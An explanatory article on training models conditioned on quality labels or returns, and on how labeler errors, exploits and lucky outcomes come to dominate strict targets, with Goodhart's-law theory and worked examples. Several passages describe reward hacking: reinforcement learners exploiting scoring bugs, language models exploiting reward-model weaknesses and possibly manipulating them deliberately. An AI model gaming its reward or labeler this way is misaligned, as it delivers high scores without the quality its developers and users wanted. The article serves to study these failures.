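# Conditioning on quality labels and the errors it selects for

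## What it means to ask a model for its best-labeled output

Conditioning on quality labels is a way to get good output from a machine-learning model trained on data of mixed quality. The developer attaches a label (a tag or number rating the item's quality) to each training item, trains the model on the items and labels together, and then asks it for output with the best label. Grading billions of sentences by hand would cost too much, so software usually assigns the labels, and it makes mistakes.

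In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to train a language model that would not write abusive text. They split 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. They put a tag meaning "good" before each sentence that scored below a chosen toxicity threshold and a tag meaning "bad" before every other sentence. They then trained a small language model to predict both the text and the tags, and prompted it with the "good" tag. According to Detoxify's scores, which had also determined the tags, the output was far less toxic than that of a model trained without tags.

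The abusive sentences stay in the training data so that the model can learn grammar and facts from them. The tag marks them as text that nobody will request.

### Label, train, request

The same procedure works for games. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied it to recorded play of Atari games and to simulated robots, with the score in the place of the toxicity classifier. In both settings there are three steps:

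1. Label the data. For text, the labeler (whatever assigns the quality label) can be a classifier such as Detoxify or a fixed rule. Korbak and colleagues also used a checker that counts breaches of Python's style guide. It can be a reward model too, meaning a model that has learned from human judgments to predict how much people would approve of an output. For a game, the scoring code already supplies the numbers, and the label is the return: the total reward over one episode of play.
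2. Train on data plus label. For text, the tag goes in front of the sentence. Korbak and colleagues left it off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability. For a game, Chen and colleagues wrote each moment of an episode as three entries in a row: the reward still to come before the episode ends, the situation, and the action that the player took. The model learned to predict the action from the entries before it.
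3. Request a label. For text, the user puts the "good" tag at the front of the prompt. For a game, the user names a return, such as an expert's score. After each action the program subtracts the reward just earned and passes the remainder to the model as its new goal.

The target is the label or score that the user requests. For text models, researchers call the whole procedure conditional training. A model that picks actions given a requested return is called a return-conditioned policy, and the decision transformer is the best-known example.

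### Where the technique came from

Korbak and colleagues cite conditional training of text generators from as early as 2017. The version most like theirs is *CTRL* (2019), in which Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. A control code at the front of each passage named its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, instead of p(x), the probability of the text alone. Most codes set a style or subject. The closest to a quality label was a review's star rating, which rated the product rather than the writing.

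Game playing got its own version in the same year. A standard reinforcement learning system learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, then picks actions with high predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the companion paper on training agents this way. A tutorial, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), writes the training loss as

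$$L = \lVert a - \pi(s, r) \rVert^2$$

where a is the action in the data, s is the situation, r is the reward that the action earned, and π is the policy, the network that picks actions. Training pushes the network to reproduce the action that earned r in situation s. To get the best action afterwards, the user sets r to the maximum.

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) explains why poor play is useful here. A clumsy attempt doesn't show how to earn a high reward, but it is an accurate example of how to earn the low reward it received, so all the data can be used for training. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Korbak and colleagues point out that their "good" tag serves the same purpose as a high requested return.

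Later work used the text version for more than toxicity. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-source group LAION, Rallio (2023) put machine-written tags and a synopsis in front of whole documents. In a toy demonstration, changing only the tags made the same model act as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one. Rallio also reports that Google used control tokens to create its PaLM 2 language model.

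### The labeler's score and the quality behind it

The proxy score, U, is the number the labeler gives an output. The true quality, V, is what the labeler's makers wanted to measure. The labeling error, X, is U − V. An insult in words that Detoxify doesn't recognize has a high U, a low V and therefore a large X.

The base distribution, p(x), is what the model produces when nobody requests a label, and it approximates the training data. Conditioning means sampling from the model given that the output carries a stated label. The selected fraction, q, is the share of the base distribution that meets the target, so a small q is an extreme target. For a model that has learned its data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the result of conditioning:

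$$p(x \mid \text{label}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{label} \mid x)}{p(\text{label})}$$

Here p(label | x) is the probability that the labeler gives x that label, and p(label) is q. True quality does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the output only through p(label | x), which includes the labeler's mistakes. An insult that the classifier always misses has p(label | x) = 1, so conditioning makes it 1/q times as common, the same boost that a flawless sentence gets. More training won't fix this, since a better model copies the labeler's behavior more exactly.

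An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100,000 items include 10,000 excellent ones and 100 exploits, which earn a high score through a fault in the labeler or the environment without having the wanted quality. A lenient "good" label goes to 9,000 of the excellent items, all 100 exploits and 900 ordinary items. Then q is 10%, and a request for "good" returns an exploit one time in a hundred. If a strict "best" label goes to only 100 of the excellent items and all 100 exploits, q is 0.2%, and half the output consists of exploits. The labeler has the same faults in both cases, but the strict label excludes most of the excellent items and none of the exploits. Real scores may not follow this pattern. If excellent items score near the top of the scale and exploits score in the middle, raising the target reduces the share of exploits in the output.

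It also matters whether the label stands for a range of scores or a single score. The "good" tag means a score of at least the threshold t, so a model given that tag samples from all outputs that score t or higher. A decision transformer's target means a score equal to t and selects only outputs with that score. With a moderate t, the "good" tag still includes every exploit at the top of the scale, in proportion to its share of the outputs that score at least t, while the target excludes anything that scores higher. Any plan to ask for a good score instead of the best one therefore depends on which kind of label the model learned.

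With a numerical target, a user can also request a return that no recorded episode reached. Then p(label) is zero, the answer is undefined under Bayes' rule, and the network extrapolates. Kumar and colleagues rely on some extrapolation, since they want a policy that generalizes to larger returns than those in its data.

### Filtering, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Developers can also use the scores to filter the data, training only on items that score at least t. With perfect learning, this gives the same output as conditioning on "at least t", but the model is never trained on the rejected data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups filtering by return and conditioning on return under "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

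Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, which is roughly a top-1/n output. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step to raise the scores of its outputs, and it can move the model far from the base distribution unless the developer penalizes the drift.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure that drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Conditioning exactly on the top fraction q of outputs gives log(1/q), or about 6.9 when q is 1/1,000, so the two methods select about equally hard. They experimented with best-of-n and reinforcement learning and left decision transformers to future work, though in a footnote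 they suggest testing these by requesting each proxy score in turn and measuring the true score of the output.

### The attraction and the worry

Chen and colleagues illustrate the appeal with a task in which an agent has to find the shortest path through a network of points, losing one point of reward for every step until it reaches the goal. The training data consisted entirely of random walks. When the researchers asked for the highest possible return from each point, the model produced shortest paths. These scored far better than the average demonstration, though the model had learned from the demonstrations alone. Under Bayes' rule, an output with p(x) = 0 also stays at zero however well it would score, so ideal conditioning can't produce a strange way to please the labeler that the base distribution lacks.

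Conditioning on a high quality label can bring out strange behavior already present in the base distribution. If one recorded episode got a huge score through a bug, that episode has the best label in the dataset, so asking the model for its best-labeled output means asking it to reproduce the bug. The model has no information besides the label about which high scores its makers would approve of.

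### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Failures of this sort are examples of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. Overoptimization, in which the proxy score rises while true quality falls, is the strong form.

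*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four variants by mechanism. In its basic setup, a regulator can't see the goal and keeps every state whose metric is at least some value c, which is the same as the "at least t" request.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Selecting for a high U selects for a high V and also for a high X, so the chosen items are worse than their scores. Suppose a reward model grades essays with some random error. The essays with the top grade are mostly good essays on which the error also happened to be generous. Gao and colleagues give the size of the effect when V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

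$$E[V \mid U = u] = E[V] + \bigl(u - E[V] - E[X]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If both averages are zero and both variances are equal, an essay with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality is only half the score, but a higher target still produces better essays. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

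Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches items unlike those on which the score tracked quality. In Gao and colleagues' example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and the top label then goes to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limits. Korbak and colleagues guarded against a related problem by scoring sentences rather than whole documents, because Detoxify had been trained on short comments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

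Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose careful writers tend to cite sources, so a reward model learns to score citations highly. A request for top-scoring text then returns text with citations, much of it by careful writers. If a developer instead runs a script that pastes citations into sloppy documents before labeling them, the scores rise but the quality doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection alone, even when based on a mistaken understanding of the causes, can worsen the regressional and extremal effects but doesn't produce the causal one. Ideal conditioning is selection, so it mostly avoids this variant. Although the user sets the "good" tag by hand, the model responds as if the labeler had assigned it.

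Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with goals of their own. A web publisher who works out which features raise a quality classifier's score can fill worthless pages with them. Even if such pages are a tiny share of the web, they may be a large share of the pages with the best label, because publishers designed them to get it. Gao and colleagues thought the language models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but warned that more capable ones might.

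Manheim and Garrabrant use the same heading for a related case, in which the regulator's own incentives lead an agent to optimize the metric. Recorded game play can come from such an agent. Chen and colleagues, for example, used Atari data from a reinforcement learning system trained to raise its score. When such a system learns to exploit a bug, the recordings include the exploit with a high return as its label.

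## Theory: what lies at the top of a score distribution

When a user requests a score of at least t, the quality of the output depends on how the labeling errors are distributed. If the errors are ordinary random noise, raising the target improves quality, but by less than the increase in score. If a few items score very highly for reasons other than quality, the items above a strict target can be worse on average than items picked at random. Both results hold even for a model that has learned its data perfectly, and a real model adds its own errors.

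### Independent normal errors

Take the earlier case of essays graded with random error, and let V and X be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Expected quality is then half the score:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

This follows from symmetry, because V and X have identical distributions and someone who knows only their sum has no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other.

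For an "at least t" request, expected quality is half the average score of the selected items. The top 1% of items have an average score of 3.77 and an average quality of 1.88. For the top 0.1%, the averages are 4.76 and 2.38. A perfect labeler would have picked items with average qualities of 2.67 and 3.37, respectively, so the noise removes about 29% of the possible gain at either target. Although quality falls short of the score, each increase in t still raises the average quality of the output.

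Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, attribute this to how quickly the tail of a normal distribution falls off. Among values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also at least five above it. Very large values of either error or quality are therefore far rarer than moderately large ones, so most items with a high total have a moderate amount of each.

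The labels become less informative near the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the normal case, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring items falls to zero, but extremely slowly. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all items, 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.25 within the top 0.1%. Grades therefore give little help in choosing between two top-graded essays, though the essay with the higher grade is still more likely to be the better one.

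### Adding a few exploits

The next example adds exploits to the data, using numbers invented to show the mechanism. Out of every 1,000 items, 999 are honest and one is an exploit. Honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an honest item's expected quality is half its score. Exploit scores follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, but every exploit has a true quality of −1, which is worse than the average honest item.

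Take a target of at least 3.09, which an honest item reaches about once in 1,000 tries:

1. Honest items above the target make up 0.999 × 0.00100 = 0.00100 of the base distribution.
2. An exploit reaches 3.09 unless it falls more than 0.91 below its own mean, so its chance is 0.819. Exploits above the target make up 0.001 × 0.819 = 0.00082 of the base distribution.
3. The selected fraction q is the sum, 0.00182. Exploits are 0.00082 / 0.00182 = 45% of it.
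4. The honest items above 3.09 have an average score of 3.37 (the height of the normal curve at 3.09 divided by the area beyond it). Their average quality is half of that, 1.68.
5. The average quality of everything selected is 0.55 × 1.68 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.48.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Target | Selected fraction q | Share of exploits | Average quality, honest items only | Average quality, everything selected |
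|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| at least 1.645 | 5.1% | 1.9% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| at least 2.326 | 1.1% | 8.7% | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| at least 3.09 | 0.18% | 45% | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| at least 4 | 0.053% | 94% | 2.11 | −0.81 |

The honest items keep improving as the target rises, just as in the normal case. The average quality of the whole output peaks at a target of about 2.3 and falls below the unselected average a little past 3.3. A developer who tried 1.645 and then 2.326 would see quality go up and might reasonably decide to raise the target further.

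Rarer exploits cause the same problem, but only at a higher target, because conditioning multiplies an exploit's frequency by at most 1/q. With one exploit in 100,000 items, exploits make up under 1% of the output at a target of 3.09, about 14% at 4, and 85% at 5, where average quality is negative again.

The result depends more on where the exploits score. Suppose their scores cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one item in 1,000 is still an exploit. Exploits make up about 2.5% of the output at a target of 2.326 but only 0.1% at a target of 4, because few of them score that high. Asking for the best label is the right policy with a labeler that scores exploits this way.

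In the original example, a model that learned single scores instead of ranges returns exploits less often. A request for a score of exactly 3.09 returns an exploit 7% of the time, compared with 45% for "at least 3.09", because most exploits that score above 3.09 score well above it.

### Heavy tails and light tails

The exploit example assumes one distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study whole classes of distributions as t grows without limit. Most of their paper concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence, so the penalty does little to prevent them. To check that this problem was not specific to the penalty, they also studied E[V | X + V ≥ t], the expected quality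 of items that score at least t. Ideal conditioning on "at least t" gives exactly this expected quality.

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which makes a single enormous value much more likely than it would be under a normal distribution. Their theorem for heavy-tailed error, Theorem 5 in the paper, has four conditions:

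- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent draws of X exceeds a very high value about twice as often as one draw does, because a large sum nearly always comes from one huge draw.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. In symbols, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

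Under these conditions,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

so with an extreme enough target, selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the output is no worse than the unselected average. What disappears is the whole benefit of having labels.

Suppose, for example, that quality V follows a standard normal distribution and that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for x of 1 or more. To reach a target of 100, an item of average quality needs an error of at least 100, while an excellent item with V = 3 needs one of at least 97. An error of at least 97 is only about 10% more likely than one of at least 100, so high quality barely helps an item reach the target, and the selected items have nearly the same mix of quality as the whole dataset. Expected quality is about 1.1 at a target of 4,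 0.3 at a target of 10 and 0.03 at a target of 100.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. For moderate values, the tail of the error X is so flat that conditioning leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. Very negative values are already rare, and reaching t from them takes an even larger error. If V is large but well short of t, X must also be fairly large, and two large values are less likely than one huge error. Values of V near or above t could reach t with little error, but V has such a light tail that they are too rare to affect the result.

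The theorem for light-tailed error, Theorem 6, again assumes that V and X are independent. It requires that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) goes to 0, so that each further unit of error becomes disproportionately rare. V needs a finite mean and no upper bound. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V > t] = \infty$$

For any quality level c, an item below c needs at least one more unit of error to reach the target than an item above c + 1 does. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 is 110 times rarer than an error above 4, and an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than an error above 9. The share of selected items below c therefore falls toward zero as the target rises. This holds for every c, so average quality grows without limit. The u/2 result for the normal case is one example.

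Neither theorem covers exponential errors, which lie on the boundary between the two cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out an example in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Once the target passes 1, raising it further therefore leaves expected quality unchanged, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors average 0.1, expected quality stays at about 0.9.

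Heavy-tailed error doesn't necessarily cause failure if quality is also heavy-tailed. When V has a sufficiently heavier tail than error, the theorem applies with the two variables swapped, so extreme scores come from quality instead of error. When the tails are equally heavy, Thomas and Kwa show that an extreme score comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. This could matter for tasks such as finding research ideas, where a few items may be worth far more than all the rest.

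These results describe limits, but real targets are finite. A simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests roughly where quality begins to fall. It drew random pairs of quality V and error X and kept the pair with the highest sum out of n, for n up to 65,536. In most settings the standard deviation of quality was twice that of the error, so the score was a good guide for ordinary items. With normal errors, quality kept rising up to the largest n. The simulation also covered six combinations in which the error was lognormal or followed a Student's t distribution. In five of them, quality rose at first and began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000, roughly equivalent to selecting the top 1% or 0.1%. In the sixth, the decline came much later. With a Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, selection never noticeably improved quality.

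A high overall correlation between score and quality is therefore only weak evidence that strict selection is safe. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb under which a correlation of 0.99 makes it unwise to select more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They warn of falling returns from stricter selection, which need not make the selected items worse than average. Even in what they call the strong form of Goodhart's law, where score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, those items can still be better than average.

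### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because nobody would use a random-token generator as a base model.

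Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output. Llama would produce that sequence with probability about e^(−1340). No usable target could make conditioning produce an output that rare.

Both reward models looked light-tailed in the 2024 result, which is good news for anyone who conditions on their scores, but the evidence has limits. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the score U, while the theorems concern the tail of the error X. They regard a light-tailed score as a strong indication of light-tailed error, since V and X would otherwise both have to be heavy-tailed and cancel out. They also could not search all possible sequences. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses has an 85% chance of being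 absent from a sample of 16,000, but a strict target could still make it common in the output.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) similarly states that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. It also finds that the upper tail of the scores grows heavier when a language model learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The shape of the tail thus depends on both the labeler and the text. Human-written web pages may need different treatment from the output of a model trained against the labeler, even when the same labeler scores both.

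The tail of the raw scores can mislead, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. To create heavy-tailed rewards, they raised each score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign, which stretches the top of the scale but leaves the ranking unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a standard divergence penalty depends on the size of the rewards, and training on the stretched scores eventually lowered the ratings from a stronger reward model. Conditioning on the top 1% would return the same items before and after the stretch. Squashing the scores into a narrow range can reduce the problem in reinforcement learning, but it can't remove any exploits from the top 1%. The two theorems apply on the scale where the score equals quality plus independent error, and a histogram of scores doesn't show whether the labeler uses that scale.

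Scores bounded between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's probabilities, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and t cannot grow without limit. The important question is then which items score close to the maximum. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study this setting and estimate the shape of the distribution's upper end separately for each prompt. They use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, for distributions in which many responses score close to the maximum, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the measurements of Kwa and colleagues. They argue that a reward model's mistakes do the most damage when many responses score near its maximum, so they recommend cautious selection for prompts of that kind and aggressive selection where high scores are rare.

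### When the error depends on the quality

Both conditioning theorems assume that V and X are independent, and Kwa and colleagues write that this "seems to be violated in practice". This assumption is the weakest point of the theory, more so than the choice between heavy and light tails.

If the error X is independent of quality, selecting for a high score does no worse on average than picking at random, however heavy the tail of X. An item of quality v reaches the target score t with probability Pr(X ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises, so selection either shifts the output toward better items or leaves it unchanged. Thomas and Kwa leave the proof as an exercise.

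This guarantee fails in the table of exploits, where average quality is −0.81 at the strictest target, so quality and error can't be independent there. An exploit with a score of 4 and a quality of −1 has an error of 5. Ordinary noise almost never produces an error that large, so nearly every item with an error above 4 is an exploit, and the average quality of such items is −1 instead of 0. The tails in the example are light, since all the scores come from two normal distributions. Heavy tails therefore didn't cause the failure, and a developer who checked only for them would have missed it.

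Real exploits are likely to follow the same pattern, because the feature that raises the score often lowers the quality. If a reward model scores length, padding earns extra points and makes the answer worse to read, so error and quality move in opposite directions at the top of the scale. A review posted under Thomas and Kwa's essay uses smiles as an example. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy person, but it indicates nothing in a world where most such faces belong to inanimate copies. The reviewer doubts that this kind of breakdown behaves like independent noise.

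Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually falls when a model is optimized hard against a small reward model. That shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because outputs with very high error have features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models after all, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

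The theorem can fail if independence is replaced by the weaker assumption that the labeler is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality, V, is standard normal. Items with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other items get a perfectly accurate score. This labeler is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, but a score of 6 almost always goes to a mediocre item with a large positive error, because an item whose true quality is 6 is far rarer. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, since items near V = 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Under either figure, expected quality levels off instead of growing without limit.

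El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every quality level, but the thickness of its tail varies with quality. Extreme scores then come from whichever quality level has the thickest tail. If that level is terrible items, expected quality falls toward minus infinity as the target score rises. Checking the mean and variance of the labeler's errors at every quality level would not reveal the problem.

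Dependence between error and true value can also help. Thomas and Kwa point out that some excellent work is easier to check than mediocre work. For example, a computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. But they expect that ambitious plans will usually vary more in true value and also be harder to judge, so the items with large stakes would also have large errors.

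## Theory: what conditioning does to a policy, and the part played by luck

Conditioning a policy on a high score can produce bad decisions even when every score in the data is accurate. In many games and real tasks, the result depends on chance as well as on the actions taken, so a high score may reflect luck rather than good choices. Labeling error is a separate problem, and fixing one does not fix the other.

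### Imitating successful episodes

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes the simplest version of the method. An original policy, π₀, produces episodes, and each one gets a yes-or-no label for success, such as a correct answer or a good rating from a person. The developer keeps the successes and trains a new policy, π₊, to imitate the actions in them. Developers of language models do this when they sample many answers from a model and fine-tune it on the ones that score well. With perfect learning, the new policy is

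$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Q(s, a) is the probability that the episode ends in success if the policy takes action a in situation s and then carries on as before. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions π₀ would take in s. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success makes an action with twice the average chance of success twice as common.

Russo proves that π₊ also solves a trust-region problem, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement that keeps the new policy close to the old one, because data from the old policy provides little information about a very different one. The developer normally chooses how to measure the distance and how much of it to allow, but chooses neither with success conditioning.

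The measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

It equals zero when the two policies are identical and becomes very large if the new policy often takes actions that the old one hardly ever took. Ceasing to take an action that the old policy took increases it much less.

The amount allowed depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

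$$I(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

Action-influence measures how much the chance of success depends on which action is chosen, among those π₀ tries. It is zero if those actions all succeed equally often. π₊ achieves the largest gain in success rate of any policy whose average chi-squared divergence from π₀ is no greater than the average action-influence. Both averages weight each situation by how often successful episodes pass through it. The gain is a first-order estimate, so it ignores changes in which situations the policy reaches.

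In every situation, three quantities are exactly equal:

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = I(s)$$

The left side is the relative gain in success from taking one action from π₊ and then returning to π₀. If π₊ differs little from π₀, it has therefore improved little. Developers can check for this by computing the divergence from the two models' action probabilities, which requires no new episodes or labels.

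Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a game with one choice between two levers. Lever 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and lever 2 with probability 0.505. The original policy pulls each half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. Lever 1 accounts for 49.5% of the successes and lever 2 for 50.5%. π₊ pulls the levers in those proportions, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The relative gain, the divergence and the action-influence all equal 0.0001. Always pulling lever 2 would give a success rate of 0.505, so conditioning gives only 1% of the possible improvement.

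### What the guarantee covers

Russo also proves that exact conditioning can't lower the success rate. Following π₊ from any situation onward raises the success rate above π₀'s by a fraction at least as large as the action-influence in that situation. Russo calls the method conservative for this reason, and because when it fails, it typically changes almost nothing.

As in the Bayes formula, only the label counts here, so the theorem promises nothing about true quality.

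A fixed chi-squared limit would help protect against rare exploits. Russo shows that under such a limit, the highest probability a policy can give to a rare action shrinks roughly with the square root of the action's original probability. With a limit of 1, an action that π₀ takes 0.1% of the time can rise to only about 3.3%. But in success conditioning, action-influence sets the limit, and a reliable exploit raises action-influence.

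The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. An exploit makes up 0.1% of the original policy's actions and always earns the label. All other actions earn it 0.01% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0011, so the exploit's new share is

$$\pi_+(\text{exploit}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.0011} \approx 91\%$$

The action-influence is about 826, which allows the policy to move that far. If the ordinary successes are real and the exploit never completes the task, conditioning raises the labeled success rate from 0.11% to 91% but lowers the true success rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110,000, even though every part of Russo's theorem holds.

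If ordinary actions earn the label half the time, the same exploit only doubles, to 0.2%. But the 1/q cap on an exploit's growth applies only to a single round. Developers often sample from the improved policy, label the new episodes and imitate the successes again. Each round would double the odds of the exploit, so after ten rounds it would make up just over half of all actions. Russo shows that if the developer collects new episodes after every small training step, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

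### Thresholds that help and thresholds that harm

Many scores are graded, so the developer has to turn them into yes-or-no labels. For scores between 0 and 1, Russo's method labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its score, so an episode that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of counting as a success. The success rate then equals the average score, so the guarantee applies to it.

In practice, developers usually set a threshold and count everything above it as a success. That label is a proxy for the average score, and Russo's Proposition 7.1 compares the two:

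$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy label}}{\text{gain from the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \mathrm{Corr}\bigl(Q(s,a),\, \tilde Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Both gains are measured in the true objective, and the marks over I and Q indicate values under the proxy label. The square root is amplification, or how far conditioning moves the policy, and it is larger when the label separates actions more sharply. The correlation is alignment, or how closely an action's chance of earning the proxy label tracks its true value. When alignment is negative, more amplification makes the loss bigger. In the exploit example, with true success as the objective, alignment is −1.

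Russo illustrates the tradeoff with 100 levers that the original policy pulls equally often. One special lever has rewards that average 0.9 and stay close to it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards tend to fall near 0 or 1. The table shows results calculated from Russo's reward distributions.

| Label | Special lever earns it | Another lever earns it | Special lever's share after conditioning | Average reward |
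|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| faithful | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives more than twice the gain of the faithful label, because the special lever nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. Above about 0.97, conditioning makes the policy worse than it was before, because the special lever rarely gives a reward that high, while the erratic levers sometimes do. All the labels and rewards in this example are correct.

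### Lucky episodes with correct scores

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the same failure in a decision transformer, which receives an exact return as its target. Their smallest example has three actions, and the recorded player chose each a third of the time:

- The safe action always pays 1.
- A gamble pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5.
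- Another gamble never pays exactly 1.

The safe action returns 1 every time, but it accounts for only two-thirds of the recorded episodes that returned 1. The other third used the gamble. When conditioned on a return of 1, a model that has learned the data perfectly copies those proportions, so its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The mistake comes from selecting episodes by their result. The episodes that returned 1 include every gamble that paid off and none that lost, so in the selected data the gamble looks as safe as the safe action. When the model is used, asking for a return of 1 changes its actions but not the odds that a gamble pays off. More data or a better labeler wouldn't help, since the scores contain no error.

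Russo's guarantee holds here in a narrow sense, since the share of episodes that return exactly 1 rises from one half in the recorded data to five-sixths under the conditioned policy. But that share is a poor proxy for average return, because it ignores how low the returns are in the episodes that fail.

Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained policy reaches a requested goal every time if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal does not help predict how the environment will respond to an action. The gamble violates this condition because a return of 1 reveals that the gamble succeeded.

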